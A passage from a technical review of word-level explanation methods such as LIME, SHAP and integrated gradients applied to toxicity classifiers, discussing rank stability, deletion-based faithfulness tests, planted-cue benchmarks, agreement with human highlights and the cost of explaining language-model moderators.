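Each insult's attribution gets smaller as the number of insults grows. The next table assumes that any one insult is enough for a score of 0.95. The LIME column follows from Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas for a long comment and a large bandwidth.

| Insults in the comment | Deletion effect, each | Shapley value, each | LIME, each | Equal-weight regression, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
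| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

A moderation tool that highlighted only words with attributions above 0.2 would highlight nothing in the comment with five insults. Highlighting the highest-ranked words in each comment, however small their attributions, would be safer.

Repeating the same insult is less of a problem for LIME, which by default deletes all occurrences of a word together. If a comment contained "idiot" twice and no other insult, LIME would give the word full credit, while occlusion that masks one occurrence at a time would give both occurrences zero. But LIME treats "idiot" and "idiots" as different words, so a comment with both has the same problem as one with "moron" and "idiot".

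### Copies that nobody would write

Surrogate methods also rely on the classifier's scores for fragments of a comment. For example, deleting words from "The people who run this site are complete idiots" might leave "people run are idiots". Training on whole comments does little to determine how the classifier scores such a fragment, but the regression uses that score to estimate every word's attribution.

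A classifier's sensitivity to text length, which Dixon and colleagues observed in theirs, could distort an explanation. Suppose a classifier's score rises by 0.01 for each word removed, whichever word it is. LIME would then give every harmless word a coefficient of about −0.01. A reader might conclude that the classifier treats "the" and "this" as signs of politeness, when it is only responding to the number of words.

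Because altered copies differ from real inputs, a developer can also deliberately hide what a model relies on. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models for tabular data that discriminated on real inputs but behaved fairly on altered copies, so LIME and SHAP did not reveal the discrimination.

### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, use a language model to avoid broken text. Their method works as follows:

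1. Choose which words of the post to keep and which to replace.
2. Have the language model fill the gaps with fluent text while leaving the kept words unchanged. In half of the copies, the new words should preserve the classifier's prediction. In the other half, they should push it towards a different class.
3. Score each copy with the classifier.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression, as in LIME, but give more weight to copies that are close to the original in both wording and meaning.

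The method uses only 20 copies per explanation. Mihaila and colleagues tested it on a BERT classifier and 50 HateXplain posts the classifier had correctly labelled as hateful or offensive. They compared its attributions with the words HateXplain's annotators had highlighted. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a highlighted word gets a higher attribution than an unhighlighted one. A second measure, PR-AUC, depends more on how many of the top-ranked words the annotators had highlighted.

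| Method | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.336 | 0.234 |
| LLiMe (a language model paraphrases freely) | 0.480 | 0.312 |
| Partition SHAP (removes neighbouring words in groups) | 0.521 | 0.415 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.579 | 0.491 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.627 | 0.485 |

Comparing attributions with human highlights measures plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues describe the results as an improvement in fidelity. A classifier can reach the right answer by relying on a group's name or a hashtag, and an accurate explanation of that classifier would get a low ROC-AUC.

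The language model may also account for some of the agreement with the annotators. Its training data reflects which words people find offensive, and this influences the harmless replacements it writes. The method also tends to replace words already estimated to be important. Its explanations may therefore look sensible partly because of the language model, regardless of which words the toxicity classifier relies on.

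LIME's ROC-AUC of 0.336 is suspiciously low, since random attributions would score about 0.5. Reversing the sign of every LIME attribution would raise it to 0.664, which is higher than LIME-LLM's. LIME may have explained the wrong class, because its code explains one fixed class unless the user requests the predicted one.

The results on two other datasets fit this suspicion. LIME's ROC-AUC was 0.255 on ungrammatical sentences, which all belong to one class, and 0.510 on film reviews split evenly between positive and negative, where such mistakes would roughly cancel out. Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's default bandwidth as 0.75, although the default for text is 25. This doesn't prove that they made a mistake, but the gap between 0.336 and 0.627 is only weak evidence that deletion is the cause.

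The comparison also depends on the language model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main results. On the same posts, LIME-LLM's ROC-AUC was 0.659 with Gemini 3 Flash but 0.550 with GPT-4.1, which was lower than the score for integrated gradients. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked its paraphrases of abusive text.

Fluent replacement also means that an attribution compares a word with whatever the language model wrote in its place, so it reflects the effect of substituting the word more than the effect of deleting it. The argument about classifiers A and B still applies. The explanation can't show how the classifier would score "idoit" unless one of the 20 copies contains that spelling.

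### Different rankings for the same text

LIME can also hide a word simply because a different random sample would have ranked it higher. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how much LIME's rankings change when the text stays the same. They compared rankings using rank-biased overlap:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ_d p^(d−1) · (number of words shared by the two top-d lists) / d

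The formula compares the top word of each ranking, then the top two, the top three and so on. The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more weight on the highest ranks.

Changing the number of copies from the default of 5,000 to values between 1,000 and 7,000 gave rankings that were on average 82% similar to the original for texts of about 11 words, 84% for texts of about 29 words, and 71.5% for film reviews of about 230 words. Some of the difference comes from the smaller samples, so repeated runs with 5,000 copies should agree more closely.

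They then searched for small changes in wording that would alter the explanation. They left the top-ranked words unchanged and replaced less important words with similar ones. They kept a replacement only if the classifier still predicted the same class and the ranking moved further from the original. The table shows, for BERT, the share of top-ranked words that stayed at the top.

| Texts | Words compared | New run, same text | Random rewording | Targeted rewording |
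|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | top 5 | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | top 3 | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| Short texts about gender | top 2 | 87% | 75% | 71% |

Much of the instability existed before any words were changed. On the short texts, which are closest in length to online comments, random rewording had almost as much effect as the targeted search. However, random rewording may sometimes have replaced a top-ranked word, which would make the explanation look less stable than it was.

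Burger, Chen and Le also ran the search on 300 tweets from a hate speech dataset. On average, 78% of the top two words stayed in the top two. In one tweet about liberals and Israeli Jews, the search changed "think" to "thinking". "Thinking" then rose from fifth place to first, while "liberals" fell from first to second and "israeli" from third to fourth.

The second ranking would leave a moderator worse informed, but it may still describe the classifier correctly. The tweet already contained "thinking", so after the edit LIME removed two words at once instead of one. More generally, the search only required that the predicted class stay the same. The classifier may have responded differently to the new wording without changing its decision, and a faithful explanation should then change too.

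The result also depends on the similarity measure. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, repeated the search with several measures. The next table gives the share of short texts for which the search reduced the similarity of the two explanations to 50%. In the last column, a word and its replacement count as a partial match if their meanings are similar.

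| Similarity measure | Standard version | Similar words count as partly the same |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 100% | 86% |
| Jaccard index | 88% | 0% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 2% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 40% | 40% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 28% | 14% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 7% | 0% |

The Jaccard index is the number of words that two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. If an edit changes "vomit" to "puked", the index counts one word as lost and another as new, even if both have the same rank and nearly the same attribution. This study's version of Kendall's tau counts the positions at which the lists differ, so moving the first word to the end makes every position differ, although the other words stay in the same order.

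Burger and colleagues conclude that such measures can exaggerate how unstable LIME is. The 2023 study is less open to this objection because it used RBO and its search did not replace the top-ranked words. It also criticised Sinha and colleagues for using only 500 copies and for allowing edits to the top-ranked words. The evidence still shows that LIME's rankings can change, but a claim that they change "in 88% of cases" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

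### Preferences for certain positions and words

Some explanation methods favour certain tokens even when there is nothing to explain. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas. They trained each model ten times and recorded which token each method ranked first.

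An explanation method with no preference should rank every position and every kind of token first equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured how far methods depart from this even distribution, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1. The table gives averages over their three artificial datasets.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Kind of token, BERT | Kind of token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
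| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The plain gradient was the most biased towards particular positions. With ModernBERT, for instance, it often gave higher scores to the start of a sequence of full stops and commas. If it did the same with comments, it could rank an opening "you" above an insult near the end.

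Some of these preferences may come from the models, because a network can respond more strongly to some positions even if it has learned nothing useful. But different methods had different preferences when explaining the same model, so the model can't be the only cause. Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that differed most from the others usually had the strongest preference.

They then tested the methods on real text, using classifiers that detected statements about cause and effect almost perfectly. Each input had three sentences, either all or none of which contained a causal statement, and the dataset included every order of the three. The top-ranked word should therefore fall in the first, second and third sentence equally often. For causal texts and ModernBERT, LIME came very close to this even split, with a distance of 0.01, compared with 0.11 for Partition SHAP. For BERT,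 the explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence. LIME's rankings were also the most consistent across models trained with different random starting values. For BERT, its top words were mostly causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken".

These results favour LIME over some alternatives, but none of the texts were toxic comments. A moderation team could run a similar check by moving a sentence with an insult from the beginning of a comment to the end. If the insult's attribution falls but deleting the insult still changes the classifier's score by the same amount, the explanation method is probably biased by position. If the attribution and the score change both fall, the classifier itself gives less weight to insults at the end.

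## How can we test whether an explanation is faithful?

Most tests of faithfulness remove the words that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's score falls. Such tests favour explanation methods that also work by deleting words. Training a classifier on a planted cue avoids this problem. When researchers did this with Wikipedia comments, the best method for one type of network was among the worst for another. Comparing an explanation with the words that people highlight measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Researchers have to test an explanation on edits to find out whether it predicts the effect of editing a word.

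### Removing the top words, or keeping only them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two widely used measures for a benchmark of seven datasets, none of them about toxicity. Both start from r, the words that an explanation ranks highest:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

x is the text, and f is the probability the classifier assigns to the class it predicted for the full text. For a comment flagged as toxic, f is the toxicity score. If r contains the words that produced the score, removing them should lower the score a lot, and keeping only those words should leave it almost unchanged. A faithful explanation therefore has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

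Suppose a classifier gives "Only an idiot would believe this" a score of 0.95, and an explanation ranks "idiot" first. The comment scores 0.15 without that word, and "idiot" alone scores 0.85. The comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, and the sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. Now suppose another explanation ranks "believe" first. If the comment scores 0.94 without that word, and "believe" alone scores 0.05, the comprehensiveness is 0.01 and the sufficiency is 0.90.

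Either measure can mislead when used alone. In the earlier comment with two insults, either insult is enough to keep the score at 0.95. An explanation that names only "moron" therefore has a perfect sufficiency of 0 but also a comprehensiveness of 0. Warnecke and colleagues' descriptive accuracy and LEMNA's deduction test resemble comprehensiveness, while LEMNA's synthetic test resembles sufficiency.

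### Averaging over several cut-offs

The result depends on how many words count as the top words. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeat the measurement for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results. The table shows this for an invented 20-word comment with a score of 0.95, with fractions of a word rounded up.

| Share of words | Number of words | Score without them | Score with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
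|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| Average | | | | 0.62 | 0.16 |

In a comment this short, the first two cut-offs both select a single word, so the top word counts twice. DeYoung and colleagues chose percentages because their datasets range from sentence pairs of about 16 tokens to articles of several thousand. For comments, fixed numbers of words would be easier to interpret.

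Sufficiency is negative when the top words alone score higher than the full text. In the table, the four top words score 0.97 because the other sixteen words lower the score slightly, as "please" might. A fragment can also get a high score because it looks unlike anything in the training data. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the top words raises the score, which suggests the explanation highlights the wrong words.

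### Why deletion tests favour deletion methods

LIME computes its attributions from the classifier's scores for shortened texts, and the comprehensiveness of those attributions is also measured from scores for shortened texts. LIME could therefore score well by capturing how the classifier treats fragments, even if the classifier treats whole comments differently.

In *Explaining Offensive Language Detection* (2020), Risch, Ruff and Krestel compared LIME with the white-box method LRP on the Jigsaw toxic comment data. For each classifier, they took the comments it had correctly flagged as toxic and deleted words, starting with those given the highest attribution. After four deletions per comment, every classifier labelled more than 80% of its comments harmless. LIME and LRP did about equally well on a linear classifier, but their explanations of a recurrent network differed considerably. Risch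 and colleagues warn that LIME is tailored to this test and may have an unfair advantage.

The test also could not show which classifier had the best explanations. The linear classifier's accuracy fell fastest, but each classifier had its own set of correctly flagged comments. The recurrent network's set included insults recognisable only in context, and deleting a few words is less likely to make those look harmless.

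Risch and colleagues also used a test that deletes no words, the explanatory power index. It multiplies each word's numerical vector by the word's attribution, adds the results, and measures how often a simple classifier can recover the predicted class from the sum. For the recurrent network, LRP reached 99.7% and LIME 99.5%, compared with 84.7% for the word vectors without attributions. However, the attributions in harmless comments were much smaller overall, so the simple classifier may have recovered the class from the size of the sum, even where the attributions were assigned to the wrong words.

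The most direct way to do well on a deletion test is to search for the words whose removal lowers the score most. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, tried four such searches on six text datasets. The best of them beat the next-best method by up to 17 percentage points of comprehensiveness. It was also the only method that consistently beat trying random sets of words with the same amount of computation, which LIME and integrated gradients failed to do. High comprehensiveness shows that a method is good at finding words whose deletion matters, so it is the right test for someone who wants to know about deletions.

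### What is wrong with unnatural texts?

Earlier critics objected that when words are removed, a score may fall because the text has lost information or because it has become strange. Hase and colleagues find this argument too weak because, for a given trained classifier, removing the words undoubtedly caused the score to change. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, and the training data contain no such fragments. The classifier's scores for them depend partly on accidents of training, such as its random starting weights.

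They illustrate this with a classifier trained on single words. To measure a word's importance, one replaces it with a mask token, which never occurred in training. The comprehensiveness of any word is then

f(word) − f(mask)

Suppose two training runs produce classifiers that both score "idiot" at 0.90, but the first scores the mask at 0.20 and the second at 0.60. The comprehensiveness of "idiot" is then 0.70 for the first classifier and 0.30 for the second, although both have learned the same thing about the word.

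Deletion tests can also fail to detect a bad explanation method. Kamp and colleagues applied both measures to their models trained on random labels, where the plain gradient strongly favoured certain positions. On the one dataset they checked, comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for every method, and sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00. These scores did not distinguish the gradient from the other methods, and its sufficiency of 0.00 would normally count as a good result. The models had nothing to learn, so the finding applies most clearly to classifiers that perform badly.

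### Ways to avoid unnatural texts

One remedy is to have a language model replace the removed words with fluent text, then average the classifier's scores over several replacements. With ten replacements at each of five cut-offs, measuring comprehensiveness takes 50 queries per comment instead of five. The result also depends on the language model. If it replaces "idiot" with another insult, the score hardly falls and a correct explanation looks wrong. Hase and colleagues found that some ways of replacing words produced less unnatural texts than others, but changing the classifier's training helped much more.

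This method trains the classifier on every text twice, once in full and once with only 5% to 50% of its words, so that shortened texts are no longer unfamiliar. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average. The method may suit toxicity classifiers less well, because the shortened copies keep their original labels. When only 5% of the words remain, a toxic comment with one insult has usually lost it but is still labeled toxic, so the classifier may learn to give harmless fragments higher toxicity scores. The method also cannot test explanations of a classifier that is already in use, because retraining produces a different classifier.

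Another remedy is to delete the top-ranked words from every text in the dataset, train a new classifier on what remains, and measure how much accuracy it loses. This takes a training run for each explanation method and cut-off, and it tests large sets of explanations together rather than individually. The new classifier may also rely on different words. If the original relied on "idiot" and the new one learns to recognise the same comments by "pathetic", accuracy will barely fall, and explanations that correctly ranked "idiot" highly will look unfaithful.

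All of these remedies except fluent replacement require training a classifier, so outsiders cannot use them on Perspective.

### Planting a cue

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made sure they knew which words a classifier relied on before explaining it. One of their three datasets was Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, of which 9% were toxic. The procedure works as follows:

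1. Choose a cue made of invented words that never occur in the data.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the cue at random positions, and set each copy's label according to the cue, whatever the text says. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the cue. The first classifier should be right almost every time, and the second should do no better than chance.
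5. Explain the first classifier's predictions and check whether the cue words rank highest.

The researchers used three kinds of cue. In the simplest, one invented word meant "toxic" and another meant "harmless". In the second, these words counted only if a third invented word was also present. In the third, two invented words counted only if both were present, and the label depended on which came first.

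All the classifiers trained with a cue were at least 99.7% accurate in step 4, while those trained without it were right half the time. Training with the cue lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Precision is the share of cue words that appear among the top k words of the explanation, where k is the number of words in the cue. The table gives the toxicity results for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. LIME used 3,000 altered copies.

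| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, word order | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
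| LIME, words deleted | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| LIME, words replaced by a placeholder | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The L2 version of the gradient was nearly perfect on BERT but poor on the LSTM, and integrated gradients showed the opposite pattern. Using a mask token as the baseline improved integrated gradients on BERT, but only to 0.70 for the simplest cue. LIME found single cue words in both networks but did worse when the cue had two parts. For the word-in-context cue on BERT, both parts appeared within the top 77 places of LIME's ranking on average, compared with the top two for the L2 gradient.

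Removing a cue for "harmless" from a comment that is harmless anyway may barely change the classifier's output, which would put deletion methods at a disadvantage. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with cues that always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. When LIME used only 100 copies, its precision for the simplest cue in BERT fell from 1.00 to 0.67. Averaging the gradient's coordinates instead of taking their L2 norm lowered precision from 0.99 to 0.41. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, which used averages, found single planted words in only 12–13% of film reviews. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) chose the L2 gradient for BERT because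 of Bastings and colleagues' results.

The results on BERT fit the suspicion that deletion tests favour LIME. In DeYoung and colleagues' tests, LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness than gradients on all five datasets where the classifier included BERT. In tests with planted cues, the L2 gradient did at least as well as LIME in nearly every comparison. This isn't proof, because the BERT-based classifiers differed between the studies and DeYoung and colleagues do not report which version of the gradient they used.

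A planted cue is unrealistically easy to detect because it is an invented word that determines the label every time. In the Wikipedia data, perhaps 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A real comment also contains other words that affect the score, and nobody knows their correct ranking. Bastings and colleagues trained each classifier only once. The test is most useful for ruling methods out, since a method that misses a perfect cue in one type of network is unlikely to find a weaker one in the same type.

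### What people highlight

Plausibility tests often use HateXplain's annotator highlights, which researchers call human rationales. Some studies keep only the words that at least half of the annotators marked, while others keep every word that anyone marked. The second rule gives a longer list, so scores based on the two rules are not comparable.

Another source is the toxic spans task at SemEval-2021, a competition for language-processing systems. Participants had to find the parts of a post that make it toxic, and the organisers scored their answers against spans marked by people.

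One way to measure agreement is to divide the number of words that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. DeYoung and colleagues count a match only if this overlap is more than 0.5. If people marked "stupid idiot" and the explanation marks only "idiot", the overlap is exactly 0.5 and counts as a miss. DeYoung and colleagues also use token F1, which gives partial credit. In this example, precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.67.

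Judging explanations by how well they agree with people can favor the wrong one. Suppose that a classifier has learned to associate "mosque" with toxicity and gives "The mosque is run by idiots" a score of 0.90, and that annotators have marked only "idiots". The scores in the table are invented.

| Top-ranked word | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 |
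| mosque | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |

The explanation that agrees perfectly with the annotators hides the fault involving "mosque". A developer who chose explanation methods by their agreement with annotators would prefer this explanation and might never discover the fault.

The two qualities also diverge in real data. In DeYoung and colleagues' tests, LIME scored higher than attention weights on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, but attention weights agreed better with people on five of them.

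Agreement with the toxic spans can still reveal something about classifiers if the explanation method stays the same. *Explaining the Predictions of Text Toxicity Classifiers* (Sjöstedt, 2021) used LIME to explain five classifiers and compared the results with the spans. BERT was the most accurate, and its attributions matched the spans best. Naive Bayes, a simple word-counting method, ranked last on both measures. More accurate classifiers may rely more on words that people consider toxic. But LIME may also describe some classifiers better than others, and five classifiers are too few to establish a trend.

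### Training a classifier to agree with people

Some researchers use human highlights in training so that the classifier's explanations resemble them. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* adds a penalty when BERT's attention weights differ from the highlights. The table compares the resulting classifier with others on HateXplain.

| Classifier | Explanation | Overlap F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
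|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | attention | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.118 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT with HateXplain's own attention training | attention | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT with HateXplain's own attention training | LIME | 0.112 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| BERT trained to predict hidden highlights | attention | 0.141 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| BERT with the new penalty | attention | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

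The new penalty quadrupled the overlap with human highlights, and people had also marked 94% of the words that the model highlighted. The paper describes the explanations as more faithful, but their comprehensiveness of 0.417 was the lowest of the six. Sufficiency did improve, to slightly below zero, which means the highlighted words alone gave about the same prediction as the whole post.

This pattern makes sense because the penalty applied to only one of BERT's 144 attention heads. Training can make that head match the highlights while the others still influence the prediction in other ways. False alarms for identity groups also hardly changed, with a BPSN AUC of 0.718 compared with 0.709 for ordinary BERT.

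In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) applied such a penalty to four kinds of explanation. They used HateXplain and BullySent, a dataset of about 6,500 posts that mix Hindi and English. They then removed either a fixed number of top-ranked words or every word with an attribution above a threshold. The table shows how far the classifier's confidence fell after each kind of removal.

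| Explanation | HateXplain, fixed number | HateXplain, threshold | BullySent, fixed number | BullySent, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients was the most faithful method on both datasets, citing falls of 0.72 to 0.82. That range leaves out the 0.41 on BullySent, where gradient × input did better with a fixed number of words. A threshold can also select many more words in one post than in another, and removing more words usually lowers the score more. Each row describes a separately trained classifier, so the differences may come from the classifiers as well as the explanations. LIME was also at a disadvantage because it used only 128 altered copies of each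 post.

The figures 0.417 and 0.82 are not directly comparable, because the studies used different networks, classes, cut-offs and languages. The possible fall also depends on the classifier's confidence, since a probability of 0.60 can fall by at most 0.60, while one of 0.99 can fall by almost 1. It is better to compare each figure with the fall after removing random words from the same texts, using the same classifier and cut-offs. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues measured an average comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random words. Neither hate speech study includes random words in its table of results.

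### A test for edited words

High comprehensiveness does not show how a classifier would score "idoit" or a synonym. Wang and colleagues tested explanations against one kind of substitution, swapping group names, and found that the more faithful methods were not better at detecting unfair predictions. The same approach works for other edits if one commits to predictions before scoring the edited comments:

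1. List the kinds of edit that matter, such as typos, synonyms and group swaps. Apply them to words with high and low attributions alike, and have people check that the edited comments are still as toxic as the originals.
2. Set aside some of the edits as a held-out set. It should contain words and replacements that do not occur in the rest.
3. Explain the original comments.
4. On the remaining edits, estimate for each kind of edit how much the score changes per unit of attribution. If the classifier fails to recognise any typo, this factor will be close to 1 for attributions that measure deletion effects. If it recognises every typo, the factor will be close to 0.
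5. Use the factors to predict the score changes for the held-out edits, and write the predictions down.
6. Score the held-out edits and compare the results with the predictions.

The next table shows four words from an invented comment, "Your pathetic blog is full of garbage", which scores 0.90.

| Word | Attribution | Fall in score after a typo | Fall in score after a synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
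| pathetic | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| garbage | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| blog | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| full | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

For typos, the attributions rank the words in the correct order, with a rank correlation of 1. They are less reliable about how much the score changes, because a typo in "garbage" lowers it by only 0.04. For synonyms, the rank correlation is 0. A developer could use this explanation to choose which words to misspell in a robustness test, but not which words to replace with synonyms. One comment would prove little, so a proper test needs hundreds of comments, with separate results for each kind of edit and for comments near the threshold.

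The explanation also has to predict the effects of edits better than simpler methods do. Someone with a list of common insults could correctly predict, without any access to the classifier, that misspelling "pathetic" matters more than misspelling "full". If attributions are no more accurate than such a list, they don't help predict which edits matter.

Explaining 200 comments with LIME's default settings takes a million queries, or more than 11 days at one query per second. Scoring ten edited versions of each comment takes 33 minutes at the same rate. An auditor who already knows which edits matter should therefore score them directly. Explanations are worth computing only when there are too many possible edits to try, and only if they have passed a test like this one on the same classifier.

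## Do these explanations still work when a language model does the moderating?

LIME and Kernel SHAP can explain a language model's moderation decisions if the model returns probabilities, but one explanation with LIME's default settings may cost several dollars. The results are harder to interpret when the model reasons before it answers, because the post's words then affect the decision partly through text the model has written. A model can also write reasons for its own decision, and these can describe an insult that no single word conveys. However, in the main study of such reasons, models often contradicted the reasons they gave, and even a consistent reason may have had no effect on the decision.

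### From Perspective to language models

Jigsaw attributes the closure of Perspective to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool. It offers no direct help with moving to another service. Discourse makes discussion software with a Perspective plugin. A reply on its support forum says that customers now use its language model feature, which the reply says can do the same work and adapt to each community. When a user objected that Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough, another reply pointed out that this model was several versions behind. A few forum posts are weak evidence of a trend, but they describe a system in which both the model and its instructions can change.

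Such changes to Perspective have altered results. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, also changed.

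A faithful explanation of why one of those 10,000 prompts was scored as toxic would have been out of date after the update. If the update had arrived halfway through a LIME run, LIME would have fitted its regression to a mix of scores from two different classifiers.

Undocumented behaviour can distort an explanation even without an update. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 85 words, and that its documentation didn't mention this limit. Deleting an insult after that point would not change the score. Deleting harmless words earlier in the comment could move the insult within the limit and raise the score, so LIME could give those harmless words negative coefficients.

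Not all of the replacements solve the problem. The model behind OpenAI's moderation service, omni-moderation-latest, may change. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have open weights, so a site can keep using one version, but they take their definition of harmful content from a prompt. Hartmann and colleagues warn that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. They recommend using open-weight models with clear versions and disclosing the prompts and settings. For an explanation, it also makes sense to save the altered copies and their scores so that others can refit the surrogate after the model is gone.

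Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to study Perspective's errors, but they cannot compute new word-level explanations from them, because LIME needs scores for copies of each text with some words removed.

### Turning an answer into a score

A surrogate needs a number for each altered copy, and a language model produces words. If the prompt asks for "yes" or "no", the usual solution is to compare the probabilities of the two answers:

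score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20, the score is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. The remaining 0.20 belongs to other answers, and it can grow when a copy has lost most of its words, since the model may reply that the text is incomplete. The score then depends on two small probabilities and means little, so it is worth checking that the "yes" and "no" probabilities still add up to nearly 1.

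Language models often give probabilities close to 0 or 1, which makes attributions look small. The logarithm of P(yes)/P(no), called the log odds, avoids this. Suppose removing a word lowers the log odds from 6 to 4. P(yes) falls only from 0.998 to 0.982, although the evidence for "yes" has weakened considerably. Attributions computed from log odds are therefore better for finding influential words, though those computed from P(yes) are more relevant when moderation depends on whether P(yes) crosses a threshold.

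If the provider returns only the answer, the user can record 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". When the model samples its answers at random, LIME's coefficients stay the same on average but become noisier. In an equal-weight regression with 5,000 copies, the standard error from this sampling is at most about 0.014 per word. When the model always gives its most likely answer, the regression explains the decision instead of the score. If nearly all of a post's copies then get "yes", the coefficients will be close to zero.

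### Altering the post or the policy

A language model prompted to moderate reads a policy as well as the post, and its decision can depend on either. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) proposes a regression to estimate how the components of a prompt affect a model's results, an idea that also applies to the clauses of a moderation policy. In the invented example below, a model gives "The referee is a clown" a score of 0.90.

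| Removed | New score | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|
| "clown" from the post | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| "referee" from the post | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| the rule against insults | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| the rule against threats | 0.90 | 0 |
| the exception for criticism of public figures | 0.96 | −0.06 |

A user who appeals would want to know about both "clown" and the rule against insults. The table also shows the developer that the model partly applies its own standard of toxicity, since the score stays at 0.55 without the rule.

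LIME should normally alter only one part of the prompt at a time. If it deletes words from the whole prompt, many copies will lack parts of the question, and the coefficients will mostly show which words are needed to specify the task.

### What one explanation costs

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimate that explaining 50 GPT-4o predictions, using 1,000 altered copies for each, would cost more than $100. LIME's default of 5,000 copies would raise the cost per explanation from about $2 to about $10. The cost depends on prompt length, and moderation prompts may be shorter.

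The next table gives an estimate for a 20-word post and 500 tokens of policy and instructions. It uses the GPT-4o-era prices that Liu and colleagues list and assumes that an average copy has about 12 tokens left. The middle column assumes that the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning for each copy.

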